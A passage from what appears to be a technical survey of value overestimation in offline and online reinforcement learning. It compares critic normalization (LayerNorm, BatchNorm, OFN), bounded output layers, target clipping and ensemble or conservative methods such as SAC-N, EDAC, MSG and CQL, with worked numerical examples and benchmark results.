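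The average score over six AntMaze datasets rose from 29.6 to 80.8. Part of the gain came from a second change, which trained the actor more often on successful trajectories. LayerNorm alone reached 73.1, slightly below the 77.2 of the best earlier method in the comparison. The base method's best scores during training had averaged 75.4, so it had often learned to solve the mazes and then lost the ability.

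For example, in one maze task, an agent with a weak constraint towards the recorded actions first achieved a decent score, but then its values diverged and the score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the values stable, but made the agent copy its poor data too closely to get through the maze. Adding LayerNorm made the weak constraint usable.

#### Very little data

The tests on sparse data, in which all the standard offline methods had diverged, covered nine datasets from three simulated robots. Expert performance scores 100 on each dataset, or about 900 in total. With only 1% of the transitions, adding LayerNorm to the critic raised the total for Conservative Q-Learning from about 50 to 300, and for TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3's actor, from 70 to 228. These totals average only about 33 and 25 points per dataset, so LayerNorm stabilized learning but could not make up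 for the missing data. With the full datasets, it changed the scores only slightly.

Yue and colleagues also tried LayerNorm online. SAC without a slowly updated target network scored close to zero on two robots, while the same agent with LayerNorm did as well as ordinary SAC.

### Better scores for other reasons

Jelley, Devlin and colleagues (2024) tested the benefit independently in *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained TD3+BC three times per setting on data from a hopping robot and a running robot. LayerNorm in the critic made learning faster and more stable. LayerNorm in the actor alone made learning worse on the running robot. Using it in both networks worked best, although it lowered the running robot's final score by a few percent.

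These tests measured returns, and returns can improve for reasons unrelated to overestimation. Jelley and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the recorded actions in the Adroit tasks. These agents had no critic and so no values to overestimate, yet they scored far higher than previously reported for the same approach. Jelley and colleagues attribute the improvement to LayerNorm, though in three of the four tasks they also gave the agents more time to finish.

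In the simulated puzzle task, where overestimation was measured directly, the critic without pessimism overestimated altered actions even though it had LayerNorm. That experiment had no version without LayerNorm for comparison.

### The highest values stay at the edge

LayerNorm may limit the height of a false peak in the predicted values without changing the action at which it occurs. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* tested this by training critics on recorded next actions and then finding the actions with the highest predicted values. The table gives the average length of these actions as a share of the maximum possible length.

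| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no LayerNorm | Highest-valued, LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium skill | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Spinning a pen, imitation data | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small ant maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large ant maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In every case the highest-valued actions lay near a corner of the allowed range, with or without LayerNorm. A function that flattens out while still rising slightly would be expected to produce this pattern. The test locates the peak but does not measure how far it rises above the values in the data. It also does not prove that every such action is bad, since strong movements are sometimes best.

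An agent that can't collect new data needs its value estimates outside the range of the recorded data to stay below the best estimate inside it. The paper therefore proposes PARS, which builds on TD3+BC and combines LayerNorm with two additions.

#### Larger rewards

The first is to multiply every reward by a constant k, which ranged from 5 to 10,000 in the experiments. Because k is positive, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how the network learns.

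The argument starts with a staircase of five equal steps, which can follow the line y = x between 0 and 1 with a maximum error of 0.2. On the line y = 5x, five steps produce an error of up to 1, and it takes 25 steps to bring the error back to 0.2. Larger targets similarly require a network to distinguish inputs more finely. A network without LayerNorm could instead fit them by making its hidden values larger, but LayerNorm keeps those values at a fixed size.

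If the network distinguishes recorded actions from distant ones more sharply, raising the values of the recorded actions has less effect on the values of the distant ones. A critic's predictions start near zero, so the values of distant actions tend to stay low while the values of recorded actions rise.

On the disc example, raising k from 1 to 100 lowered predictions outside the disc relative to those inside, but only in networks with LayerNorm. The kernel between a point at the edge of the data and points outside also shrank, as expected from the argument. The true function is higher outside the disc, so these lower predictions are pessimistic by design and not more accurate.

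The method depends on values being positive. An unseen action whose estimate stays near 100 looks unattractive beside recorded actions worth 1,000, but if the recorded actions are worth −1,000, an unseen action that stays near −100 looks better than all of them. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests shifting the rewards to keep values positive.

Larger rewards are also unsafe in some architectures. Surdej and colleagues found that rational activation functions exploded even with LayerNorm, and they attributed this to larger rewards.

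#### A penalty on impossible actions

The second addition trains the critic to give very low values to actions that the robot could never perform. If every action coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, PARS samples coordinates between 100 and 200, or between −200 and −100. On AntMaze it goes ten times further out. The full loss is

average of [Q(s, a) − y]² + α × average of [Q(s, ã) − Q_min]²,

where the first average covers the recorded actions a and the second covers the impossible actions ã. The target y is the usual one with the reward multiplied by k, and α is small, mostly 0.001 or 0.01. Q_min is the lowest value that any policy could have,

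Q_min = k · r_min/(1 − γ),

where r_min is the smallest reward. If r_min is −1, k is 10 and γ is 0.99, then Q_min is −1,000. In AntMaze the smallest reward is 0, so Q_min is 0 too.

PARS trains on actions a hundred times too large so that the function slopes downwards beyond the data without changing the values of possible actions. Scores fell when PARS sampled impossible actions too close to the allowed range. LayerNorm may also help extend the penalty's effect back towards the data. In the three-unit example, the normalized values at x = 100 and x = 10 were very similar, so lowering the prediction at 100 would lower the one at 10 as well.

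#### Results

The paper compared PARS with ten earlier offline methods.

| Tasks | Best earlier average | PARS |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 8 datasets | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Adroit, 8 datasets | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Running and hopping robots, 12 datasets | 76.3 | 77.3 |

The difference was greatest in the very large maze, where PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4 on two datasets and the best earlier scores were 22.4 and 14.2. After another 300,000 steps of online learning, its AntMaze average reached 95.2, compared with 78.4 for RLPD. Dropping the penalty once the agent went online made learning unstable.

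In experiments that varied the components separately, scores with LayerNorm tended to rise with k, and adding the penalty raised them further. Without LayerNorm, the penalty also helped, but less as k increased. PARS still uses several critics (four on AntMaze and ten elsewhere), partly to correct errors at unseen actions between the recorded ones, where neither addition has much effect. The researchers also tuned its settings for individual datasets, choosing from about ten combinations.

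The benchmark comparisons report only scores, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from reducing overestimation. A further test suggests that larger rewards also help in another way. Implicit Q-Learning's targets avoid unseen actions, so lowering the values of those actions should help it little. Yet with LayerNorm and k = 1,000, its score rose from 66.5 to 83.0 in a small maze, from 45.4 to 60.4 in a large one and from 13.3 to 36.6 in a very large one. Adding the penalty did not clearly raise scores further. The paper's explanation is that a network that distinguishes inputs more finely also estimates the values of recorded actions better.

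### Batch normalization and mixed actions

Batch normalization (BatchNorm) computes a mean and variance for each hidden unit across all the inputs in a training batch. The result for one input therefore depends on which other inputs are in the batch. At other times, such as when an agent acts, BatchNorm normally uses stored running averages of earlier means and variances instead.

This causes problems in actor-critic methods, because the critic takes recorded actions as input when it makes predictions and the actor's actions when it computes targets. Suppose a hidden unit has the values 1, 2 and 3 for three recorded state-action pairs, and 7, 8 and 9 for three pairs with the actor's actions.

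- If BatchNorm processes the two groups separately, both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the unit no longer distinguishes them.
- If it applies the recorded group's mean and variance to both, the actor's group becomes 6.1, 7.3 and 8.6, far outside the range on which the later layers trained.
- If it processes all six together, the recorded values lie between −1.29 and −0.64 and the actor's between 0.64 and 1.29. The difference survives and all the numbers are moderate.

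Bhatt and colleagues, whose activation tests appeared earlier, use the third option in their method, CrossQ. CrossQ has no target network, so it can process both groups in a single pass through the critic. According to *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), most researchers considered BatchNorm ineffective or unstable in deep reinforcement learning until CrossQ showed that it could greatly speed up learning in continuous control. The same mismatch may explain the oscillating values in Yue and colleagues' test, where the critic and its target shared statistics although their actions came from different sources.

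BatchNorm with stored statistics doesn't limit a critic's output for distant inputs. It shifts and scales each unit by fixed amounts, so a ReLU network still extrapolates linearly. LayerNorm avoids this because it computes the scale separately for each input.

#### Stored or current statistics on Atari

A DQN doesn't take the action as an input, so differences between recorded and chosen actions can't cause a mismatch in its inputs. Several groups had still found that BatchNorm made DQN agents perform worse. Palenicek and colleagues traced much of the problem to BatchNorm's stored statistics. As the network and the agent's behaviour change, averages from earlier batches no longer fit the current hidden values.

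They tested this with C51, a relative of DQN that predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns, on 26 Atari games with three runs per game. Scores are percentages of C51's final score without normalization. BatchNorm reduced the score to 72% when the target network used stored statistics, but raised it to 147% when the target network used the statistics of the current batch. Making the stored averages follow recent batches more closely gave scores between these two, and the score increased the more closely they followed.

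The next experiment raised the update-to-data ratio from 0.25 up to 12. C51 without normalization and C51 with LayerNorm improved up to a ratio of 2, levelled off and then declined above 4. With BatchNorm, the average score over training kept rising up to a ratio of 8.

Palenicek and colleagues measured scores and hidden-unit activity, not the difference between predictions and returns. Their C51 agent could only predict returns between −10 and 10, so its values could not have diverged whichever normalization they used. The results are therefore about how well the networks learned, and offer little evidence about overestimation.

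They also tested PQN, which has neither a replay buffer nor a target network. It played Pong no better than chance at the standard setting when it used stored statistics for both acting and targets, but it learned to win almost every point when it used current statistics throughout. This second version reached a final score of 4.59 over 26 games and 400 million frames, compared with 4.14 for LayerNorm, where 1 is human level. Both finished at about 4.67 with a loss based on probabilities.

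If BatchNorm computes its statistics from the current inputs, it needs a batch even when the agent is only choosing an action. PQN could easily supply one because it played 128 games in parallel. A single robot supplies one input at a time, and with one input every unit equals its own mean, so BatchNorm would set every unit to zero. The robot would need stored statistics or another source of inputs for comparison.

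### Fixing the size of the weights

A normalization layer cancels the effect of the length of the weights that feed into it, so those weights can grow without changing the output. But an update of a given size rotates a long weight vector less than a short one, so learning slows as the weights grow. One remedy is to rescale the weight vectors to a fixed length after every update. If this includes the output weights, it also fixes the limit √d‖v‖ on the Q-values of a critic with LayerNorm.

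In the C51 experiment, combining BatchNorm with fixed-length weights gave the best results at high update-to-data ratios. At a ratio of 8, the average score over training was 11.5 times that of ordinary C51 at a ratio of 0.25, and it stayed at that level when the ratio was 12. These agents also used a learning rate that decreased over time, unlike those without fixed-length weights, so the effects of the weights and the learning rate are hard to separate.

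XQC is an actor-critic agent that combines a CrossQ-style BatchNorm critic with fixed-length weights. On the same 26 games, Palenicek and colleagues report a human-normalized score of 1.02 for XQC after five million frames, compared with 0.55 for TD3 and 1.30 for MR.Q, a more complex agent. SimbaV2, a 2025 architecture for continuous control, keeps weight vectors and hidden vectors at a fixed length. It also rescales rewards and predicts a distribution of returns, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of normalization.

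Spectral normalization limits a critic's slope but not the size of its predictions. It divides a layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If every hidden layer of a ReLU critic is normalized this way, moving the input by a distance δ changes the prediction by at most ‖v‖δ. In the earlier example with a single action, the prediction rose by 1 between the edge of the data at 0.5 and the end of the range at 1. With output weights of length 1, it could have risen by at most 0.5. The critic still extrapolates in straight lines, which become steeper if the output weights grow.

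In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied spectral normalization to one layer of C51 and raised its Atari performance to about the level of Rainbow, a more elaborate agent. They recovered most of the gain without normalizing the layer, by scaling the weight updates in a similar way. The better scores thus seem to have come mainly from easier optimization, and much less from a smoother value function.

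## Output layers that limit the size of a value

LayerNorm keeps a critic's hidden values at a standard size, but the output layer still takes a weighted sum of them, so the limit on Q rises as the output weights grow. The same is true with bounded activations such as tanh. Some designs therefore change the output layer or clip Q-values to the range of returns an agent could achieve.

### Averages over learned centres

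Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, replaced the weighted sum with a weighted average. For each state s, the hidden layers output N centres a₁ to a_N, which are points in the action space, and a value vᵢ for each centre. The Q-value of an action a is

Q(s, a) = w₁v₁ + … + w_N v_N, where wᵢ = e^(−β‖a − aᵢ‖) / Σⱼ e^(−β‖a − aⱼ‖)

and ‖a − aᵢ‖ is the distance between the action and the centre. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the nearest centres have the largest. A large β gives each action roughly the value of its nearest centre, while β = 0 gives every action the plain average.

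Take three centres at −1, 0 and 1 with values 1, 4 and 2, and let β = 2.

| Action | Weights of the three centres | Q |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 2.22 |

No action can score above 4, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The prediction stays constant beyond the outermost centre, whereas a ReLU critic's prediction would normally continue in a straight line.

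The design also makes the maximum easy to find. Asadi and colleagues prove that, with one action dimension, the highest Q-value always occurs at a centre. Between two neighbouring centres, the relative weights within the group of centres to the left stay fixed, as do those within the group to the right. Moving the action to the right therefore only shifts weight from the left group's average value to the right group's, so Q changes in one direction and is highest at one of the two neighbouring centres.

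With more dimensions, Q can peak away from the centres, but its maximum can't exceed the largest vᵢ, and Q at the centre with that vᵢ approaches it as β grows. For centre values and distances like those in the example, their proof limits the gap to 0.72 at β = 2 and to 0.0003 at β = 10. An agent can therefore evaluate Q at each centre and choose the one with the highest value, without training an actor.

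On six simulated control tasks, with 20 runs per task, this agent, RBF-DQN, outscored two earlier critics designed to be easy to maximize. It matched or beat DDPG, TD3 and SAC. RBF-DQN learned online, and Asadi and colleagues compared scores, so the results don't show how accurate its values were.

#### What the average leaves unprotected

An ordinary network produces the centres and their values vᵢ, and it puts no limit on the values. In an unfamiliar state, every vᵢ may be too high, in which case any average of them is also too high.

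An unseen action in a familiar state can also be overestimated. Suppose that all the recorded actions in the example are at 0. An error there changes each vᵢ in proportion to that centre's weight at 0. For the centre at 1, this weight is 0.11 when β = 2 but only 0.00005 when β = 10, so with the larger β training hardly corrects this centre directly. If updates elsewhere raise its value to 6 through the shared hidden layers, RBF-DQN will select it, because the algorithm checks every centre when it takes the maximum. An actor might miss such a peak.

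A smaller β lets the data correct distant centres, but it also spreads any inflated target to them. Asadi and colleagues found that an intermediate β often worked best, and attributed this to a similar trade-off between generalizing too widely and too little.

### Probabilities over fixed values

C51, the agent in the Atari normalization tests, predicts probabilities for 51 possible returns. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tested critics of this kind on games, robot control and language tasks. The network outputs a score for each of m fixed values z₁ to z_m, usually called bins. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ, and the Q-value is

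Q(s, a) = p₁z₁ + … + p_m z_m.

This is an average too, but training can't change the values zᵢ, so Q stays between z₁ and z_m in every state.

Each training label is a set of probabilities. The Atari critics had 51 values from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart, so a bootstrapped target of 3.3 falls between 3.2 and 3.6. Two-Hot gives these two values probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. HL-Gauss spreads the probability in a bell curve over about six neighbouring values. C51 builds its label from the whole distribution predicted for the next state. All three train with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is large when the critic gives low probability to values to which the label gives high probability.

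#### A cap can be too high or too low

Limiting the critic's output to between −10 and 10 rules out divergence but still allows large errors. If an action's true value is 0.5, the critic can overestimate it by 9.5. Bootstrapping can sustain such errors. With no reward and γ = 0.99, a next state valued at 10 gives a target of 9.9, even if the true value is 0.

The cap can also exclude correct values. An agent that earns a clipped reward of 1 every five steps can have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 20, which this critic must underestimate.

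Below the cap, the maximum still favours actions with positive errors. Döring and colleagues therefore add a separate correction, ADDQ, to distributional critics. It shifts an update towards Double Q-learning when an action's predicted returns vary widely compared with those of other actions. But wide variation does not necessarily mean that data are missing. In their simple example with normally distributed rewards, the predicted variance equals the true reward variance on average, however many samples the agent has.

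#### Offline results

Farebrother and colleagues trained Conservative Q-Learning on 10% of a DQN's stored experience from 17 Atari games. HL-Gauss and C51 consistently outscored squared error. The squared-error critic got worse with long training, while the other two stayed generally stable. A 125-million-parameter network trained offline to play Wordle also succeeded more often with HL-Gauss, at several strengths of pessimism.

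The cap itself doesn't explain these gains. When Farebrother and colleagues kept the softmax output but trained it with squared error, the critic did no better than an ordinary one, online or offline.

Saturation may be part of the reason. Suppose a critic assigns probabilities to only two values, 0 and 10, and puts 99.99% on 10 when the target is 0. Under squared error, the gradient for the score of the value 10 is the error times p(10 − Q), or about 9.999 × 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01. Under cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of 10 minus its target probability, or 0.9999 − 0 ≈ 1. The correction to the saturated overestimate is therefore about a hundred times as large under cross-entropy.

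Another experiment used the recorded next action in the offline target instead of the highest-valued one, and most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy works better with targets that shift as the policy changes. But using recorded next actions also keeps unseen actions out of the targets, so cross-entropy would produce the same result if it reduced the harm from overestimating those actions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it measured only scores.

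A later test on D4RL gave mixed results. In *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024) switched three offline methods from squared error to HL-Gauss with 101 bins. The methods were ReBRAC, which keeps its actor near the recorded actions; Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which avoids unseen actions in its targets; and LB-SAC, which uses the lowest value from several critics. The table gives average scores before and after the switch, with the methods' other settings unchanged.

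| Method | Running and hopping robots | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 81.2 → 80.6 | 76.8 → 89.4 | 58.6 → 57.8 |
| IQL | 74.1 → 61.6 | 60.8 → 16.5 | 37.1 → 50.3 |
| LB-SAC | 74.9 → 57.8 | 3.0 → 6.8 | 31.6 → 20.4 |

ReBRAC gained most in AntMaze, where its values had previously diverged on some tasks. In one large maze its score rose from 60.4 to 85.9, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 26 to 6. The new AntMaze runs also used larger batches, which had been impractical before because of divergence, so the bins may not account for all of the improvement.

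IQL's targets contained no unseen actions whose values a cap could limit. After Tarasov and colleagues changed the loss for IQL's Q-network, its values in AntMaze became more optimistic, although they found no consistent link between IQL's values and its scores. They did not change the loss for IQL's second value network, which may have contributed to the poor results.

They also varied the range of the bins, which they had initially set from the lowest and highest discounted returns in each dataset. Widening the range often helped, and narrowing it sometimes did. A range taken from the data can be too narrow at both ends. Pessimistic methods may need values below the lowest recorded return, and an agent that joins the good start of one episode to the good end of another can earn a higher return than any recorded episode.

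### Unit-length features and high update ratios

Agents that make many updates per step of experience sometimes stop learning, and earlier researchers had blamed overfitting to the first experiences. Hussing and colleagues caused this failure deliberately. A SAC agent collected 1,000 random transitions on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, and then resumed normal training.

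The Q-values started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for the recorded state-action pairs. Overfitting should have made the values of those pairs accurate, so this growth counts against overfitting as the main explanation. More updates led to larger values and lower returns afterwards. Many runs recovered, but unlearning the inflated values took a long time.

#### Unseen actions and the optimizer

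Hussing and colleagues suspected that overestimating unseen actions starts the growth in values and that the Adam optimizer amplifies it. They tested the first idea by penalizing the actor for moving away from recorded actions during the updates without new data. The values still grew, but much less.

Adam averages recent gradients and divides the result by a running measure of their size. With ELU activations, removing the division almost eliminated the divergence, while removing the averaging made it worse. The division therefore seems to be the harmful part, perhaps because it turns even small gradients into sizeable steps. With ReLU, however, removing the division made the actor diverge instead, and Hussing and colleagues warn that learning without an optimizer like Adam can be extremely slow.

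Divergence also occurred in ordinary training. With 32 updates per step on a humanoid running task, values diverged at seemingly arbitrary times, on data the agent had already seen. On some tasks they diverged even with one update per step. Tasks with small, uninformative early rewards were the most vulnerable.

#### Dividing by the length

The remedy, output feature normalization (OFN), divides the last hidden vector φ by its length before the weighted sum:

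Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)/‖φ(s, a)‖.

The features (3, 4) have length 5, so dividing them by their length gives (0.6, 0.8). With output weights (10, 5), Q is 6 + 4 = 10. Features of (300, 400) give the same Q, so hidden layers can't raise Q by making the features longer. Q can't exceed ‖w‖, the length of the output weight vector, which is 11.2 here. LayerNorm's limit has an extra factor that grows with the layer's width.

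When training changes only the output weights and all feature vectors have the same length, a single transition cannot make values keep growing, but several transitions together can. Suppose two recorded state-action pairs have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both lead to a greedy pair with features (0.71, 0.71), so all three vectors have length 1. If both output weights equal w, the recorded pairs have value w and the greedy pair has value 1.41w. With no reward and γ = 0.9, both targets are 1.27w, so a positive w keeps growing unless the length of the output weight vector is fixed.

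In the finger task, OFN prevented the divergence even after 100,000 updates without new data, and the agent began to learn as soon as new data arrived. Its Q-values were also about the right size, at about a tenth of the total reward per episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent that steadily earns a reward r per step has a total of 1,000r and a discounted return of about 100r at γ = 0.99.

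Hussing and colleagues then tested OFN on 15 control tasks with ten runs each. At both 8 and 32 updates per step, it scored significantly higher than the same network without OFN or resets. Its average score at 8 updates matched that of an ordinary network with resets at 32 updates. OFN scored slightly lower at 32 updates than at 8, and resetting only the actor recovered much of the difference, so the critic was not the only problem.

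On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour. OFN performed very well with one update per step. With resets and 8 updates per step, it was competitive with TD-MPC2, a more complex agent that plans with a learned model of the environment.

SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower value, which counters the bias from the maximum. On one hopping task, OFN did better with a single critic, probably because using two made its value estimates too low. On some other tasks, training with one critic was unstable. Stopping runaway growth therefore doesn't remove the need to correct ordinary overestimation.

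### Clipping at the highest possible return

Training can raise the limits of radial-basis and unit-length critics, but not the limit set by fixed bins. Clipping gives an ordinary critic's targets a fixed limit too. The natural choice is the highest possible return, r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. For r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 1/0.01 = 100. The learner replaces any larger next-state value with 100 before computing the target:

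y = r + γ min(100, max Q(s', a')).

The target then can't exceed 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Clipping stops the one-weight critic from diverging but leaves a large error. With γ = 0.9, the cap is 10. The recorded pair has value w and the next pair has value 2w, so w grows by 8% per update until 2w reaches 10. From then on, the target stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and w settles at 9, although the true value of both pairs is 0. With γ = 0.99 and a cap of 100, w would settle at 99.

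Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, proved that clipping combined with a target network stabilizes Q-learning for critics with fixed features. In one of their examples, the critic has a single weight θ, and a target network alone does not stabilize it. Each refresh of the target network in effect replaces a positive θ with 1 + 1.2γθ, so θ grows without limit if γ is above 5/6. With clipping, θ converges and the greedy policy is optimal, although no value of θ gives the correct Q-values.

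The proof assumes that the agent collecting the data has some chance of taking every action in every state. Narrow offline datasets violate this assumption, as does the one-weight example with its single transition. The guarantee also allows an error of up to 1/(1 − γ) times the critic's worst approximation error. At γ = 0.99, an approximation error of 1 allows a final error of 100, which is as large as the cap.

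The original DQN instead clipped the difference between target and prediction, which limits how far one update can move a value but not how high the value can get over many updates.

#### How much a cap of 100 rules out

On Atari, a cap of 100 would have limited the most extreme estimates. In the experiments by van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 39% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning and no target network never passed 100, so the cap would not have changed them, though their values may also have been too high. The researchers note that attainable values are typically much smaller than 100, and Nagarajan and colleagues also observe that reward clipping and discounting often make returns much smaller than game scores.

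Knowing more about the task can lower the cap. If at most H rewards remain, the highest possible return is r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), which is 39.5 for r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 50. In the ventilation study, survival earned a single reward of 1, so the correct cap was 1, whereas the general formula gives 100.

If the critic's output is clipped with min(100, Q), instead of its targets, a prediction above 100 has no gradient to bring it down because the function is flat there. The agent also can't rank two actions with raw predictions of 120 and 150, since both become 100. A sigmoid output, like the one Thrun and Schwartz tested, has some slope everywhere, though very little near its limits.

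## Changing the learning rule, and how that compares with changing the network

A cap on the network's output applies to every action, whether or not the data contain it. Changes to the learning rule can be more selective, either by lowering the values of unseen actions or by keeping those actions out of the training targets.

### The lower of two predictions

TD3 trains two critics with separate weights and gives both the same target, which uses whichever prediction is lower:

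y = r + γ min(Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a')).

This rule, clipped double Q-learning, is also standard in SAC. It always uses the lower of its two estimates, whereas Double DQN can end up using the higher one.

How far the rule lowers a value depends on how differently the two critics err. Suppose that for some action their errors e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so

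min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − |e₁ − e₂|/2.

The first part averages zero. The difference e₁ − e₂ is normal with variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the absolute value of such a variable averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected minimum is therefore

−½ · σ√(2(1 − ρ)) · √(2/π) = −σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

Two critics with independent errors lower the value by 0.56σ on average. The reduction falls to 0.18σ when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to zero when their errors are identical.

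The reduction grows with σ, so the rule penalizes uncertain actions most. In the earlier example with ten actions, the standard error was 0.1 for well-covered actions and 1 for unseen ones. Two independent critics would lower the estimated value of a well-covered action by 0.06 and that of an unseen one by 0.56.

These figures are for an action fixed in advance, whereas an actor is trained to choose actions that both critics rate highly. Suppose there are ten equally good unseen actions, with σ = 1 and errors that are independent between actions. With one critic, the highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates for each action reduces this to about 0.67 if the critics' errors are independent, but only to about 1.34 if their correlation is 0.9.

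Two critics with the same architecture and data are likely to make similar errors. In the earlier example, their estimates for going right were 5.0 and 4.9, while the true value was 2.0, so taking the minimum removed almost none of the error.

### More critics

With N critics, one can write each critic's error as a shared part with variance ρσ² plus an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Taking the minimum lowers the estimate only through the individual parts, so a correlation of ρ between critics multiplies the reduction by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the average reduction in units of σ.

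| Number of critics | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.96 |

Five hundred critics with a correlation of 0.9 lower a value less than four independent ones would.

REDQ, an online method, trains ten critics but computes each target from the minimum of two picked at random. On average, this lowers the target by as much as training only two critics would. The actor is trained on the average of all ten, which makes the value estimates less noisy and helps REDQ learn with 20 updates per environment step.

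Offline learning seems to need stronger pessimism. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduces SAC-N, which raises the number of critics in SAC from two to N and uses the lowest prediction for both the target and the actor. On 18 D4RL datasets from running, hopping and walking robots, SAC-N scored 84.5 on average, compared with 73.7 for Conservative Q-Learning and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. With ten critics, taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions, and the difference grew as critics were added.

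But SAC-N sometimes needed hundreds of critics, including 500 for one hopping dataset. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose values rise and fall together as the action changes. If all the critics agree at a recorded action and have similar slopes there, they also agree just outside the data, so taking their minimum penalizes nothing. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, therefore adds a loss term that penalizes similar slopes. It scored 85.2, and on the hopping tasks it needed fewer than 50 critics where SAC-N needed 200 to 500.

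Training time grows more slowly than ensemble size, because a graphics processor can evaluate the critics in parallel. On the hopping dataset, 1,000 updates took 21 seconds with SAC, 31 with EDAC, 38 with Conservative Q-Learning and 44 with SAC-500. SAC-500 used about four times as much memory as SAC. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N's need for a large ensemble as a drawback.

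### Sharing targets and layers

Critics that train on the same target are not independent, even if they are separate networks. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that a shared pessimistic target can produce optimistic values. The analysis uses infinitely wide networks and takes the ensemble's average minus its standard deviation as the pessimistic value.

Training on a higher target usually raises other predictions, but it can lower some of them, so a pessimistic penalty can end up raising a value. Suppose the penalty is the critics' standard deviation, which is 0.1 for one next state-action pair and 1 for another. Suppose also that the second pair's value enters a training target, and that raising this target by 1 lowers the prediction for the first pair by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the second pair's penalty lowers the target by 0.9, which raises the first pair's prediction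 by 0.45. After subtracting the first pair's own penalty of 0.1, its value is 0.35 higher than it would be without pessimism.

When the critics shared targets, 221 of 1,000 simulations with randomly generated data and linear critics produced an optimistic value for at least one state-action pair. This can't happen if each critic computes targets from its own predictions and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end, because a standard deviation is never negative.

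Ghasemipour and colleagues developed MSG, an offline method that uses independent targets. In the two large ant mazes, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for Implicit Q-Learning. Versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG by only two lines of code, failed completely in the harder mazes with either 4 or 64 critics, so the ensemble's size alone can't explain MSG's advantage.

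They also tried ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of their weights. An ensemble that shared everything up to the output layer ran about eight times as fast as 64 separate networks, but the weight-sharing ensembles failed in the mazes at most settings. The formula would predict this if sharing layers increases the correlation, although the comparison measured scores and not the correlation.

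On the simpler robot tasks, the evidence conflicts. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that with four critics, shared minimum targets did as well as MSG, but with 64 they did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues used shared minimum targets on similar datasets and improved their results by adding critics. Implementation details may explain the difference, so the case for independent targets is strongest in the mazes, where an agent has to combine parts of many episodes.

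### Lowering the values of unseen actions directly

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) doesn't rely on critics disagreeing. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

average of [Q(s, a) − y]² + α × [average of Q(s, ã) − average of Q(s, a)].

The actions a come from the dataset, while the algorithm samples the actions ã from a distribution that gives more probability to actions with high current values. The penalty lowers the values of the sampled actions and raises those of the dataset actions.

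Suppose that in some state the dataset contains only "stay", with a target of 4.5, and the critic values the unseen "right" at 5.0. Let α be 1, and suppose the sampling distribution picks "right" 60% of the time and "stay" otherwise. If a table stores the values, nothing opposes the penalty on "right", so its value falls. At that sampling rate, the value of "stay" would settle at 4.8, where the pull towards the target balances the penalty's upward push. As the value of "right" falls, the algorithm samples it less often, and the penalty's effect on both actions weakens. If the algorithm sampled actions as often as they occur in the data, the two parts of the penalty would cancel.

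The penalty lowers the values of unseen actions whether or not those values are wrong. It can therefore correct an error that every critic in an ensemble shares, but it also lowers the values of good unseen actions. An and colleagues compared the agents' actions with the recorded ones and found that SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range than CQL did. They also usually scored higher.

### Keeping the agent near the data

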